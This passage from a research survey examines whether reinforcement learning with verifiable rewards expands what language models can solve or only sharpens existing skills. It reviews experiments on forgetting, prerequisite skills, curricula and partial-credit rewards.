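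They began with a small classifier for handwritten digits because they could control its pretraining. Some digits appeared much more often than others in the pretraining data. If all ten digits were included at the setting used for the main comparison, the most common would make up about 41% of the images and the rarest under 3%. They then trained the network with GRPO, rewarding correct labels. Training on common digits reduced pass@k, while training on rare digits raised it at first, before it fell as the network got worse at the common ones. A network that started from random weights showed no such decline.

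This experiment controls familiarity directly, which is almost impossible with a large language model. But it defines difficulty as rarity in the pretraining data, so the hard digits are always the unfamiliar ones. It shows how learning and forgetting can offset each other, but we can't use it to determine whether novelty or difficulty caused the learning.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained two 3-billion-parameter language models on the MATH problems. They compared training on all of the problems with training only on hard ones. This table gives pass@128 after training:

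| Model and training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, starting model | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard problems only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, starting model | 61.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| All problems | 50.4% | 51.0% | 83.4% |
| Hard problems only | 57.8% | 51.6% | 89.1% |

Training on hard problems was consistently better than training on all problems, but it rarely raised scores much above those of the model before training. Qwen's gain on MATH-500 was about one problem, and Llama scored lower than before training on two of the three benchmarks. These are single runs, so the smallest differences may not recur.

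The strongest support for the explanation came when they extended Qwen's hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps. Overall pass@128 declined, but it kept rising on the problems the starting model had failed. Chen and colleagues' run similarly made progress on unsolved problems that the overall average didn't show.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the "hard" set by first training a model on the full dataset with reinforcement learning, then discarding every problem that the trained model still never solved. The set was therefore easier than its name suggests, and the experiment provides little evidence about problems on which every rollout fails throughout training.

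### Why the same training can look like expansion or loss

The overtraining counts show how much a benchmark's mix of initially solved and unsolved problems could change the result. In that run, the model gained 14.3% of the 265 problems it initially failed and lost 21.4% of the 711 it initially solved, for a net loss of 114 problems. If it had initially solved only 100 of the 976, the same percentages would have produced about 126 gains and 21 losses. At these rates, training produces a net gain only when the starting model fails more than about 60% of the benchmark.

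Novelty could therefore affect the headline result without making any individual problem easier to learn. A model starts with more unsolved problems on an unfamiliar benchmark, so it can gain more solutions and has fewer to lose. This is only an illustration, because the percentages will differ between benchmarks and some of the gains counted here may be luck.

In their account of the "reranking illusion", Yuan and colleagues also argue that averages hide progress, but they attribute this to problems that both models can solve, which dilute the gain on harder ones. Dilution can make a large gain look small, but it can't turn a gain into a loss. Forgetting can, so it better explains results in which the trained model scores below its starting model.

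Reporting results separately for each level of difficulty is enough if the dilution account is right. If the model is forgetting, researchers also need to count the problems it could previously solve but no longer can. The losses in the overtraining run support the forgetting account.

The forgetting explanation doesn't replace the part of Yuan and colleagues' argument about incentives. Preventing forgetting would protect a model's existing abilities, but it wouldn't provide the practice on two-function problems that helped their model solve longer chains.

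Nguyen and colleagues' explanation overstates how little models forget on unfamiliar tasks. ProRL also lost solutions on generated puzzles, including the family-relationship and leg-counting tasks. Its starting model could solve many of those puzzles with enough attempts, so it had solutions to lose despite the unusual format. Forgetting here seems to depend on how many problems the starting model can solve, whether or not the task is familiar.

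Nguyen and colleagues also examine why performance on hard problems improves slowly. They compare each trained model with an approximation in which the model's output changes in proportion to the change in its weights. The approximation was close for four models trained by reinforcement learning, with an average divergence of 0.04 to 0.13, but poor for two fine-tuned models, at 12.7 and 17.9. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly reuses internal features the model already has, which makes problems requiring different features slow to learn.

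A model can still improve on problems it initially fails while staying close to its starting state. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of the weights by more than 1% and left the model's internal representations almost unchanged. The success rate on initially unsolved programming problems still rose. New combinations of existing features may be enough to solve many problems, which would fit the string-function results.

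### Which factor the table favours

Frontier models have improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. These results don't establish that novelty is the cause, and we can't place them in the table, because we don't know how familiar the environments were or how often the starting models could solve them. The models' developers don't disclose enough about training to show whether it included similar environments or which stage produced the gains, and outsiders can't sample the checkpoints from which reinforcement learning began.

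Among the experiments that we can place, the evidence suggests that expansion depends more on a task's difficulty than on its novelty. The specification results suggest that training can expand what a model solves on a fairly familiar task, while the family-relationship puzzles show that training on an unusual task can still produce a net loss. But difficulty alone is not enough, since most of the initially unsolved mathematics problems stayed unsolved, as did the PREPEND puzzles in Manufactoria, even with partial credit.

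There is still little evidence on familiar problems that the starting model never solves. The best result comes from one fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model, and the mathematics gains come largely from problems with one or two correct answers in 256 attempts. Evidence on unfamiliar tasks that the starting model often solves is also limited, and comes mainly from short string problems and a few Reasoning Gym puzzles.

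A direct test would vary familiarity while keeping the starting success rate the same. Researchers could ask a model to write pattern-matching programs in Python and in the Manufactoria language, lengthening the Python patterns until the model succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts in each language. They could then train a separate copy of the model on each set, with the same reward and number of rollouts. If the model improved equally on both, novelty would have little effect of its own. If it improved much more in the Manufactoria language, difficulty alone could not explain the gains on generated puzzles.

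## What the starting model must already know

Two models that fail a task equally often can learn very different amounts from practising it if one has every component skill but rarely combines them and the other lacks a skill the task needs. Earlier experiments suggested that starting knowledge matters. Training on string functions helped with Countdown only when the model had already learned the arithmetic, and the grammar model developed shortcuts only if its pretraining contained runs of contractions. Three further experiments and some theoretical work address how much a model must know before RLVR can build on it.

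### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used questions about invented people so that the answers could not have appeared in pretraining data. They wrote 10,000 biographies for the model to memorise and another 10,000 to supply in prompts, with 5,000 people appearing in both sets. The biographies use 39 relations, such as spouse, boss and mentor.

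Each question follows a chain of two to five relations. One asks for the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor as Amina Khan, but the model has to recall who her business partner is. The two component skills are following a chain entirely from memory and following one entirely from supplied text. Combined questions like this one require the model to switch between them.

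Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the two component skills separately and another on combined questions. They then trained both copies with GRPO on combined questions, using a pass/fail reward. The tests covered familiar chains with new people, familiar relations in a new order, and chains with a relation that appeared in no training question. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B.

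| Fine-tuning before RLVR | Familiar chains | New order | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, component skills | 26.8% | 26.9% | 22.4% |
| the same after RLVR | 82.0% | 66.7% | 50.5% |
| Qwen, combined questions | 71.9% | 60.2% | 26.1% |
| the same after RLVR | 79.3% | 67.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama, component skills | 14.9% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| the same after RLVR | 74.9% | 58.8% | 36.9% |
| Llama, combined questions | 51.3% | 41.0% | 10.5% |
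| the same after RLVR | 83.8% | 71.5% | 17.1% |

Learning the component skills first helped most with new relations. Across three runs with Qwen, the model trained this way averaged 48.8% on them, compared with 31.5% for the model that started on combined questions. On familiar relations in a new order, the two Qwen models scored about the same, while the Llama model that started on combined questions scored 13 points higher than the one that learned the component skills first.

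The researchers also fine-tuned two more copies on 10% and 20% of the combined questions, which gave them about the same starting score as the model with both component skills. All three then trained on the same 12,800 questions. The model with both skills rose from 35.2% to 73.1% on familiar chains and from 24.1% to 50.9% on chains with a new relation, while the other two barely improved. Because the models had similar scores at the start, task difficulty or a shortage of rewards probably does not explain the gap.

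Copies that had learned only one of the component skills also generalised poorly after RLVR. That result is harder to interpret because these copies started with lower scores and so had fewer successes to learn from.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that RLVR creates a new combined skill only if the model has already mastered both components, and otherwise just amplifies skills the model already has. Their pass@k curves fit this. When the starting model had the component skills, the RLVR-trained model kept a clear lead over it up to 512 attempts. When the starting model had been fine-tuned on combined questions, the two curves met by about 32 attempts.

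"Creates" may be too strong, since the starting model already answered about a quarter of the combined questions in a single attempt. Fine-tuning on separate skills may have taught it never to switch between memory and text, much as fine-tuning on single string functions may have taught Llama to stop after one. The model's mistakes are consistent with this. Before RLVR, the first error typically came less than a fifth of the way along the chain, and 86% of first errors were at facts given in the prompt. After RLVR, the first error came about 70% of the way along, and 70% of errors were failures of memory.

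The mastery requirement is also less strict than the paper's title suggests. Llama gained more than 30 points on the first two tests after fine-tuning only on combined questions. The fine-tuned model scored 3.7% on new relations when tested on the memory skill alone, compared with 69.5% for reading from text. The gains on new relations may therefore come mostly from questions whose prompt contained the unfamiliar relation. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would show whether they do.

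Imitation could produce much of the same improvement. A model fine-tuned on a mixture of memory, text and combined questions, with no RLVR, reached 80.1%, 62.9% and 43.3% on the three tests. RLVR still did better on the third test, new relations (50.9%), but training on all three kinds of question seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. As with the string functions, RLVR on the component skills alone hardly helped with combined questions.

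The starting model's score was a poor predictor of how much it would gain from RLVR. Cheng and colleagues ran RLVR from four checkpoints in the fine-tuning on component skills. Starting after 1,000 steps gave poor results, starting after 2,000 gave much better ones, and the benefit levelled off at about 3,000. Early in this period, the starting model's score on combined questions improved only moderately.

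### How much exposure is enough?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled everything the model had read. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. A program sets the number of operations in each problem and then tells the same calculation as different stories. For example:

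```
A zoo has 3 lions and twice as many elephants.
How many animals does it have?

A town has 3 primary schools and twice as many high schools.
How many schools does it have?
```

Both problems need the same two operations, 3 × 2 = 6 and 3 + 6 = 9. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final number were right.

To measure the effect of prior exposure, the researchers pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and varied the number of school problems in the pretraining data. They then trained the models with RLVR on both kinds. In most conditions, the school problems in pretraining had only two operations, so pretraining covered the vocabulary and the simplest calculations but no long school problems.

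| School problems in pretraining | School problems in RLVR | Effect on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | no transfer |
| 0.1%, two operations | 50% | no transfer |
| 1%, two operations | 50% | strong transfer, even at 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations | 0–1% | little transfer |
| 1%, two operations | 10% | pass@128 rises by over 76 points |
| 0.1%, 2–20 operations | none | substantial transfer |

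The paper's main conclusion is that about 1% exposure is enough for RLVR to build on. In the last row, however, 0.1% was enough when the examples covered the full range of difficulty, so 1% is not a general threshold. If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens of school problems, which is sparse only relative to the rest of the training data.

The model without any exposure had learned the arithmetic but had never trained on the school vocabulary. It also needed unstated rules, such as that a town's total is the sum of its different kinds of school, so its failure is not very surprising. Its reward did not improve during training, even though the RLVR problems included easy ones with two operations. Easier problems therefore don't always get training started when the model lacks the basics of a setting.

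In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained the model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran RLVR on different ranges of difficulty. On problems from the pretraining range, RLVR raised first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, with gains of up to 42 points. The starting model solved almost none of the problems with 15 to 20 operations in 128 attempts, and the training set contained none of them, so the gain on them must have been indirect, as with the string functions.

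Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations brought little progress, which fits the zero-reward barrier. Training on problems near the top of the pretraining range also brought little progress, because the model could already solve them. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range between these the model's "edge of competence" and argue that it reconciles the studies that found sharpening with those that found expansion. But their experiment doesn't separate novelty from difficulty, since problems with more operations were both harder and absent from pretraining.

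A model that knows more before RLVR can gain less from it. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harder problems in pretraining and found the largest gain at a 20% share, where pass@128 rose by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Models that had seen almost no harder problems gained less, as did models that had seen many. The final score was still higher for models that had seen more of them, so a large gain from RLVR can be a sign of incomplete pretraining.

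### RLVR before and after worked solutions

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested RLVR on ordinary mathematics instead of generated chains. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of it mathematics, and saved copies during training. From each copy, they either ran RLVR directly or first fine-tuned on one worked solution per question and then ran RLVR on the same questions.

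Direct RLVR worked surprisingly early, after just 4 billion tokens of pretraining. It raised first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school benchmark, from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When RLVR followed fine-tuning, first-attempt accuracy rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues therefore attribute sharpening to the fine-tuning that usually comes first. They hypothesize that a model can only refine solutions to the questions if it has already seen them, and has to discover its own if it hasn't.

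The contrast depends heavily on which model counts as the starting model. Fine-tuning raised pass@32 a lot before RLVR began, and from about 10 billion tokens of pretraining onward, both routes ended at about the same pass@32. Direct RLVR started from a lower pass@32 and made a similar gain to fine-tuning, but it didn't enable the model to solve more problems than fine-tuning did. A study that began after the fine-tuning would have recorded only sharpening.

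Thirty-two attempts are also too few to show that the untrained model couldn't solve a problem. Yue and colleagues' starting models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models, so these curves could still cross if the models were given more attempts.

Other differences could make the expansion look larger than it is. The pretrained copies answered after seeing eight worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models saw none and had received a small reward for correct formatting, so some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. The results for the earliest copies also come from favourable random seeds. In one unfavourable run after 4 billion tokens, first-attempt accuracy barely improved and pass@32 got worse, though the reward on the training problems looked almost the same. This instability disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

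On MATH, the harder competition benchmark, direct RLVR lagged behind fine-tuning followed by RLVR. In these experiments, relevant knowledge mattered more for RLVR than model size. A model four times the size started with higher scores but gained no more from RLVR. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain much larger. That text included over a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model had practiced on material very close to the test.

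### When a correct step pays off

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, explain mathematically why having the component skills may not be enough. In their analysis, a model chooses one skill from a fixed set at each step. A verifier checks only the final answer, and the model is trained to imitate the answers that pass, as in online RFT. They ask whether this training makes the model choose the right skill more often at each step.

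The answer depends on the task-advantage ratio, which they define for each skill at each step:

task-advantage ratio = P(final answer passes | the model chooses this skill here) / P(final answer passes | it chooses another skill here)

Training reinforces a skill when the ratio is above 1, meaning that choosing the skill makes success more likely, and suppresses it when the ratio is below 1. Suppose the model chooses a skill 20% of the time, and its final answer passes 30% of the time when it does and 10% when it doesn't. The ratio is 3, and the skill appears in 6 of every 14 successes, or 43%, so imitating the successes raises the skill's share above 20%.

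The ratio depends on the model's other abilities as well as on the task. If a model reads the right name in the prompt but can't recall the next fact, reading correctly doesn't help it reach the right answer. The ratio for reading is then close to 1, so training does little to reinforce correct reading. This could explain why Cheng and colleagues' models with only one component skill generalised poorly.

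Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the right combination if, at every step, the right skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α for some fixed α above zero, every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, and this remains true as the model improves. The number of updates needed then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, not exponentially. Training also needs more updates when α is small or when the model rarely chooses the right skill at the start. For rare skills, making the model ten times less likely to choose the right skill at the start raises the bound on the number of updates about a hundredfold.

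Their simplest favourable case is a task in which each wrong step reduces the chance of a correct final answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is one half, an answer with no wrong steps always passes, an answer with one passes half the time, and an answer with two passes a quarter of the time. Choosing correctly at any step therefore doubles the chance of success, whatever happens at the other steps and however long the chain is, so the model can learn from final answers alone.

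Parity problems lack this structure. The model reads a list of d random values, each +1 or −1, and has to multiply together the ones in a hidden subset. At each value, it chooses whether to include it. If it picks exactly the right subset, it is always right, but any other subset gives the right answer half the time, even one that is wrong in a single place. Choosing correctly at one step therefore helps only if all the other choices are also right. For a model that begins by choosing at random, the ratio is

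1 + 1/2^(d−1)

With 10 values the ratio is about 1.002, and with 30 it is about 1.000000002. The model can already include a value or skip it, which are the two skills it needs, but the reward gives it almost no information about when to use each.

Training can also settle on the wrong combination. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each also 1 or 2. The verifier accepts these answers:

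| Answer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | pass | pass |
| 2, 2 | pass | fail |
| 1, 2 or 2, 1 | fail | fail |

Always writing 1, 1 is the ideal method. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. If the first digit is 1, the answer passes with probability p. If the first digit is 2, the second must also be 2 and the prompt must be 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. So the ratio for writing 1 is

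2p / (1 − p)

which is above 1 only when p is above one third. A model that starts at 40% has a ratio of 1.33 and eventually learns the ideal method. A model that starts at 30% has a ratio of 0.86 and drifts towards always writing 2, 2, which passes half the time.

This small example reproduces the pattern behind the sharpening view. The model that starts at 30% improves its single-attempt success rate from 33.5% to 50%. But after enough training it never solves prompt 2, which it solved in 9% of attempts before training and would almost certainly have solved at least once in 64 attempts. Both models had the same skills, so their results differ only because of how often each used them at the start.

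The one-third threshold is specific to this training method, which pools the successes from all prompts. Prompt 1 is easier for the weaker model, so it supplies most of the examples. If each prompt supplied the same number of correct answers, half the examples would show the right method for prompt 2, and the model would escape the trap from any starting point above zero. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. By the same arithmetic, a model trained using GRPO with large groups would escape from a starting point of 30% but not from 20%.

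### Can RLVR create a component skill?

None of these four works shows RLVR creating a component skill from nothing. Zhang and colleagues write that RL "cannot synthesize capabilities from a void", and Cheng and colleagues say the model must already have mastered the components. Bansal and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that the model discovers new ways of reasoning, but their earliest successful run began from a model that already solved about 2% of the problems on one attempt and had been trained on several hundred million tokens of mathematics.

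The theory can't settle whether training teaches new skills, because Barzilai and colleagues assume that the model already has the skills and that training only changes how often it chooses each one. They base this assumption partly on Yue and colleagues' results. Their proof is about when a model learns to combine skills, and it would hold whether or not real models can also acquire new ones.

The experiment also does not fully support the claim about a void. Zhang and colleagues removed a setting from the pretraining of one very small model but kept every arithmetic operation, so they tested whether known operations would transfer to unfamiliar words. The failure shows that RLVR can need some prior exposure even when the calculation is familiar, but they did not test whether RLVR could teach a missing operation.

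There is strong reason to expect reinforcement learning to fail at teaching new facts. If a model has never read who Allison Hill's boss is, it has to guess, and a pass/fail reward indicates only whether the guess was right. With 10,000 possible names, a random guess would be right about once in 10,000 attempts, and each success would teach the model only one fact. Discovering a procedure, however, can help with many problems. This probably happened with the HAS puzzles, though the starting model there already seemed to know the general method.

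A direct test would be to pretrain a small model without one operation, such as division, and then include problems that use that operation in its RLVR training. The problems would have to start with single divisions and get harder. The model would also need to know the division sign and the answer format already, so that unfamiliar symbols couldn't cause a failure. The researchers would have to read the successful solutions too, because a model that divided by repeated subtraction would only be combining skills it already had.

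## When easier problems and partial credit make hard problems learnable

A model can have every skill a task needs and still fail all its rollouts, in which case it learns nothing from a pass/fail reward. Experimenters mainly get around this by adding easier problems to the training set or by rewarding partly correct answers. Both methods have worked on some tasks and failed on others where they looked likely to help.

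### Finding a path through a star graph

Prakash and Buvanesh studied the barrier with star graphs, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in jumbled order, and the model has to give the path from the centre to the end of one branch:

```
81,252  97,124  285,182  97,285  97,81  124,199
source: 97    destination: 252
```

The answer is 97, 81, 252. The other two branches end at 199 and 182. This graph has three branches of three nodes each, counting the centre. The main task had ten branches of ten nodes each, which makes 90 connections.

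Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned no reward on the large graphs. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly to its end would be right one time in ten, so this model must have made mistakes in following branches as well as in choosing them. Prakash and Buvanesh give no pass@k figure for the starting model, but the failed training run allows a rough estimate. If that run reached its limit of 1,000 steps, with at least 32 rollouts per step, the model failed at least 32,000 times, which puts its average success rate below about 0.01%.

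Besides plain reinforcement learning, they tried three methods meant for problems with scarce rewards. VinePPO scores each step of an answer by how much it changes the model's chance of success. It estimates that chance by letting the model finish the answer several times from before and after the step. Progress Rewards does the same but has a second model, the prover, finish the answers. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right, which should encourage it to vary its attempts.

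All three methods stayed at zero, as did plain reinforcement learning. Prakash and Buvanesh wrote some of the implementations themselves, so they also tested every method on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time. Every method learned that task, so the code seems to have worked.

They then went back to plain reinforcement learning and changed only the training data, adding smaller graphs in equal proportion to the large ones.

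| Graphs added to the ten-by-ten graphs | Does the model learn the ten-by-ten graphs? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | yes | solves both sizes |
| Two branches of five nodes | no | often tries two branches, then answers |
| Five branches of two nodes | no | looks up a single connection |
| All three kinds | yes | solves everything in the mixture |

In both failed mixtures, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the small graphs and none of the large ones. Each set of easy graphs rewarded a shortcut that doesn't work on the large ones. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model could solve them by trying both. When the branches had only two nodes, the path consisted of the source and the destination, which the prompt names, so the model never needed to search or turn back.

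The five-by-five graphs are small enough for the model to solve sometimes, but it still has to follow a branch through several nodes and try another if the first is wrong. A model trained only on these graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs, which it had never practised. Training on both sizes raised this to about 85%. Practice on the smaller graphs made the model good enough to earn rewards on the larger ones, which could then contribute to training too. The support argument doesn't rule out this indirect route.

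The mixture of all three kinds worked, and using it doesn't require the experimenter to know in advance which easy problems will help. The unhelpful graphs did no visible harm when the five-by-five ones were included. But these experiments used one small model and one kind of puzzle, and a mixture with many more useless problems than useful ones might give different results.

### Two curricula of similar difficulty

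Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast in Manufactoria, the puzzle language in which a program must accept or reject coloured tapes. They wanted the model to solve the HAS family, where the program looks for a run of colours anywhere on the tape. They used a curriculum instead of partial credit, training the model first on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS.

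The intermediate families were about equally difficult, judging by other models' scores. In REGEX, a program might have to accept tapes made of one or more copies of BRB followed by any number of RR pairs, such as BRBRR. In COMPR, it might have to read blue as 1 and red as 0 and accept binary numbers of at least 27 (BBRBB). The model that practised REGEX went on to solve nearly all the HAS problems, while the one that practised COMPR stayed at a low success rate.

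REGEX and HAS both require the program to track how much of a pattern it has matched, whereas COMPR requires it to compare the size of numbers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a curriculum must match the target in structure as well as difficulty, which fits the star-graph results. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known and rests on a comparison of only two families. A stronger test would rank a dozen intermediate families by similarity to HAS before training, then check whether the ranking predicted the results.

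The REGEX route also makes the HAS result look less like the discovery of a method from nothing. A model that can already write pattern-matching programs in this language has little more to learn for HAS. How it learned REGEX is the more interesting question, and the earlier basic families probably helped it learn the language.

### Why some "dense" rewards stay at zero

Dense rewards score parts of an answer instead of only the end result. Prakash and Buvanesh found that such rewards failed on the large graphs, but Sun and colleagues' model started learning HAS when it was rewarded for the share of test cases it passed. The different sources of these scores mostly explain the apparent disagreement.

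VinePPO computes the value of a step as

step advantage = estimated success rate after the step − estimated success rate before it

Both estimates come from complete attempts that either pass or fail, so the method can assign credit only when some attempts succeed. The star-graph experiments used three attempts from each point. If all of them fail, the calculation is 0 − 0, even when the step was a good one. If a good step raised the chance of success from zero to 1 in 1,000, for example, three attempts would detect the improvement only 0.3% of the time.

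Test cases can provide a training signal even when no program passes all of them. Suppose four programs pass 20%, 40%, 40% and 60% of their tests. Under a pass/fail reward, all four fail and get an advantage of zero. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so GRPO gives the programs advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then favors the program that passed the most tests.

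The closest equivalent for star graphs would be a reward for the number of correct nodes at the start of the path. None of the methods Prakash and Buvanesh tested used such a reward, so their results don't show that partial credit fails on this task.

One of their experiments fits less neatly, because the model received a training signal that didn't help it. They replaced the weak prover in Progress Rewards with the model trained on five-by-five graphs and the one trained on both sizes, both of which could already solve many of the large graphs. About 50% to 60% of steps now received a non-zero score, but the model being trained still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

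Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained. A step that helps the prover succeed may be useless to a model that can't carry out the rest. The provers may also have been too strong. The method counts the prover as successful if any of four attempts passes, and a model that is right 65% of the time would succeed about 98% of the time if its attempts were independent. Such a prover can recover from most bad steps, so its success rate is a poor measure of whether a step was good.

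Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed for a different reason. It penalises failures even when there is no success to compare them with. When N = 8 and the model almost always fails, the formula gives each failure a weight of about 7. Prakash and Buvanesh limited the weights to 3, but with the usual light KL penalty the model still ended up repeating itself. A heavier KL penalty kept the text stable but produced no successes. The method failed even on the five-by-five graphs, which plain reinforcement learning could solve. These results fit the earlier calculation for groups of failures, in which a nearly impossible answer gains almost no probability when the others are penalised.

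### What partial credit can't do

Partial credit also lets the model raise its score without getting closer to a solution. If 60% of the test tapes should be rejected, a program that rejects every tape scores 0.6. To improve on it, the model may first have to write a program that scores lower because it accepts some of the right tapes and many wrong ones. This may be part of why partial credit alone didn't solve HAS.

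On the harder PREPEND family, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. The name suggests that the program has to put colours at the front of the tape. Since the machine can paint only at the back, the program would have to move the whole tape round, one colour at a time, and recognise when to stop. A program with half of that procedure may pass hardly more tests than one with none of it. This explanation may be wrong, but partial credit is useful only if better attempts tend to score higher, and a test suite doesn't guarantee that.

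Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the long period before the success rate on HAS jumped. In experience replay, they saved the model's correct programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The success rate jumped earlier but then rose more slowly than without replay, probably because the saved programs came from older versions of the model. They then added feedback from the verifier, showing the model which test cases its finished program had failed and letting it continue. This also made the jump come earlier, but it made training less stable, and the model often kept its wrong program after seeing the failed tests.

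Replay can't overcome the zero-reward barrier by itself, because it needs a correct program to save. It makes more use of rare successes, which again suggests that successes were already occurring during the flat stretch. Feedback, by contrast, gives the model information it can use while writing, even on problems where every first attempt fails.

A short period of partial credit made training faster and smoother even on tasks that the starting model already had a small chance of solving.

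### Chains that grow one problem at a time

Generated graphs come with a difficulty setting, but most mathematics problems don't. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, made one by chaining grade-school problems from GSM8K, so that the answer to each becomes a number in the next. One of their chains runs as follows:

1. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? ($10)
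2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, $100, and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice as much. How much more does she need? ($5)
3. James writes a letter of that many pages to two friends, twice a week. How many pages does he write in a year? (1,040)

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in five stages of 200 steps each, starting with single problems and ending with chains of five. The model received a reward only if the last number was right.

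| Chain length | Before training | After training on shorter chains only | After training that included this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

Practice on single problems helped only a little with chains of two. But most of the improvement on chains of four and five came before the model had trained on chains that long. The string-function model improved on longer chains in the same way.

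The starting accuracies also show that long chains involve more than repeated arithmetic. The model solved 82.8% of single problems, so with independent errors it should have solved about 69% of chains of two and 57% of chains of three. It solved 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues describe the difference with a second factor:

chance of being right after step j = p × σⱼ × chance of being right after step j − 1

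Here p is the accuracy on a single problem, and σⱼ is the chance that the model keeps track of earlier results and uses them correctly. The reported accuracies imply that σⱼ is about 0.51 for the second problem, 0.69 for the third, 0.40 for the fourth and 0.64 for the fifth. Each step adds a large extra loss, but σⱼ does not decline steadily with length. Some of the loss may occur because the chained problems have more awkward numbers than the originals.

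Training only on chains of five didn't improve performance on long chains, and neither did training on all five lengths at once, even with the same amount of computation. The zero-reward barrier can't fully explain the first failure, because with a 3.6% success rate, about a quarter of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. The second failure contradicts the star-graph result, where a mixture of all difficulties was enough. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a model's answers quickly become less varied during training, and that each new length makes the model explore again. This is plausible, but they leave closer study to later work.

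*h1* also argues that a curriculum needs far fewer samples than training on full-length chains. If each link succeeds half the time, a chain of ten succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A model that had already mastered the first nine links would succeed half the time, so it would get frequent rewards while learning the tenth. However, the real model was far from mastering each stage when it moved on to the next. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version is more cautious than that of the 2025 version. It changes the claim that a curriculum "achieves" an exponential improvement to "could achieve", and drops the claim that accuracy on longer, competition-level benchmarks rose by a factor of up to 2.06.

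*h1* is weaker evidence for capability expansion than the star graphs. The trained model still outperformed the alternatives with up to 128 attempts per problem, but its starting model already solved some chains of every length on the first attempt. A maximum of 128 attempts is also small for studies of this question.

### Composing whole environments

Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, applied the same idea to task generators. They started with 300 environments, each a program that creates a problem and computes its answer. Their system, RACES, automatically joins environments into a chain when the output of one has the right type to be the input of the next. It then turns the chain into a problem where the model must work through the steps in order, arrange shuffled steps so that they lead from a given start to a given result, or choose which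 of the listed steps to use and arrange them. RACES can also put several unrelated problems into one prompt.

The scores below are averages over benchmarks of programming, mathematics, logic, instruction-following and long documents, none of which RACES used in training.

| Model | Before training | Trained on single environments | Trained on composed environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
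| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

Composed training did better each time, though by no more than 2.5 points. It also needed fewer environments. With only 50 to combine, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 and the DeepSeek model 50.2, both higher than with 300 single environments. Reward rose more slowly during training on composed problems, so a fast-rising reward was a poor predictor of transfer.

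Xiang and colleagues report that longer chains helped up to a length of five and then hurt. But the average scores for lengths two to six were 50.8, 50.7, 51.0, 51.2 and 50.7, and a half-point range is too narrow to establish a best length without repeated runs. The problems in which the model had to choose the steps as well as order them are clearer evidence of an upper limit on difficulty. The 4-billion-parameter model earned almost no reward on these, and the researchers left them out of its training.

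RACES drew chain lengths at random rather than ordering problems from easy to hard, with lengths between 2 and 12 in the main runs on sequential problems. Training still succeeded, whereas Motwani and colleagues' random mixture had failed. The reward may explain the difference. For these chains, RACES gives credit for the correct answers before the first mistake, so a model that gets the first three of five steps right and the fourth wrong earns 3/5. The model can then learn from long chains before it has mastered short ones. But RACES also used larger models and different tasks. Running *h1*'s random mixture with this reward would be a simple test of whether partial credit can replace an ordered curriculum.

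The RACES results are average scores, so they can't show whether the models solved anything that was previously out of reach.

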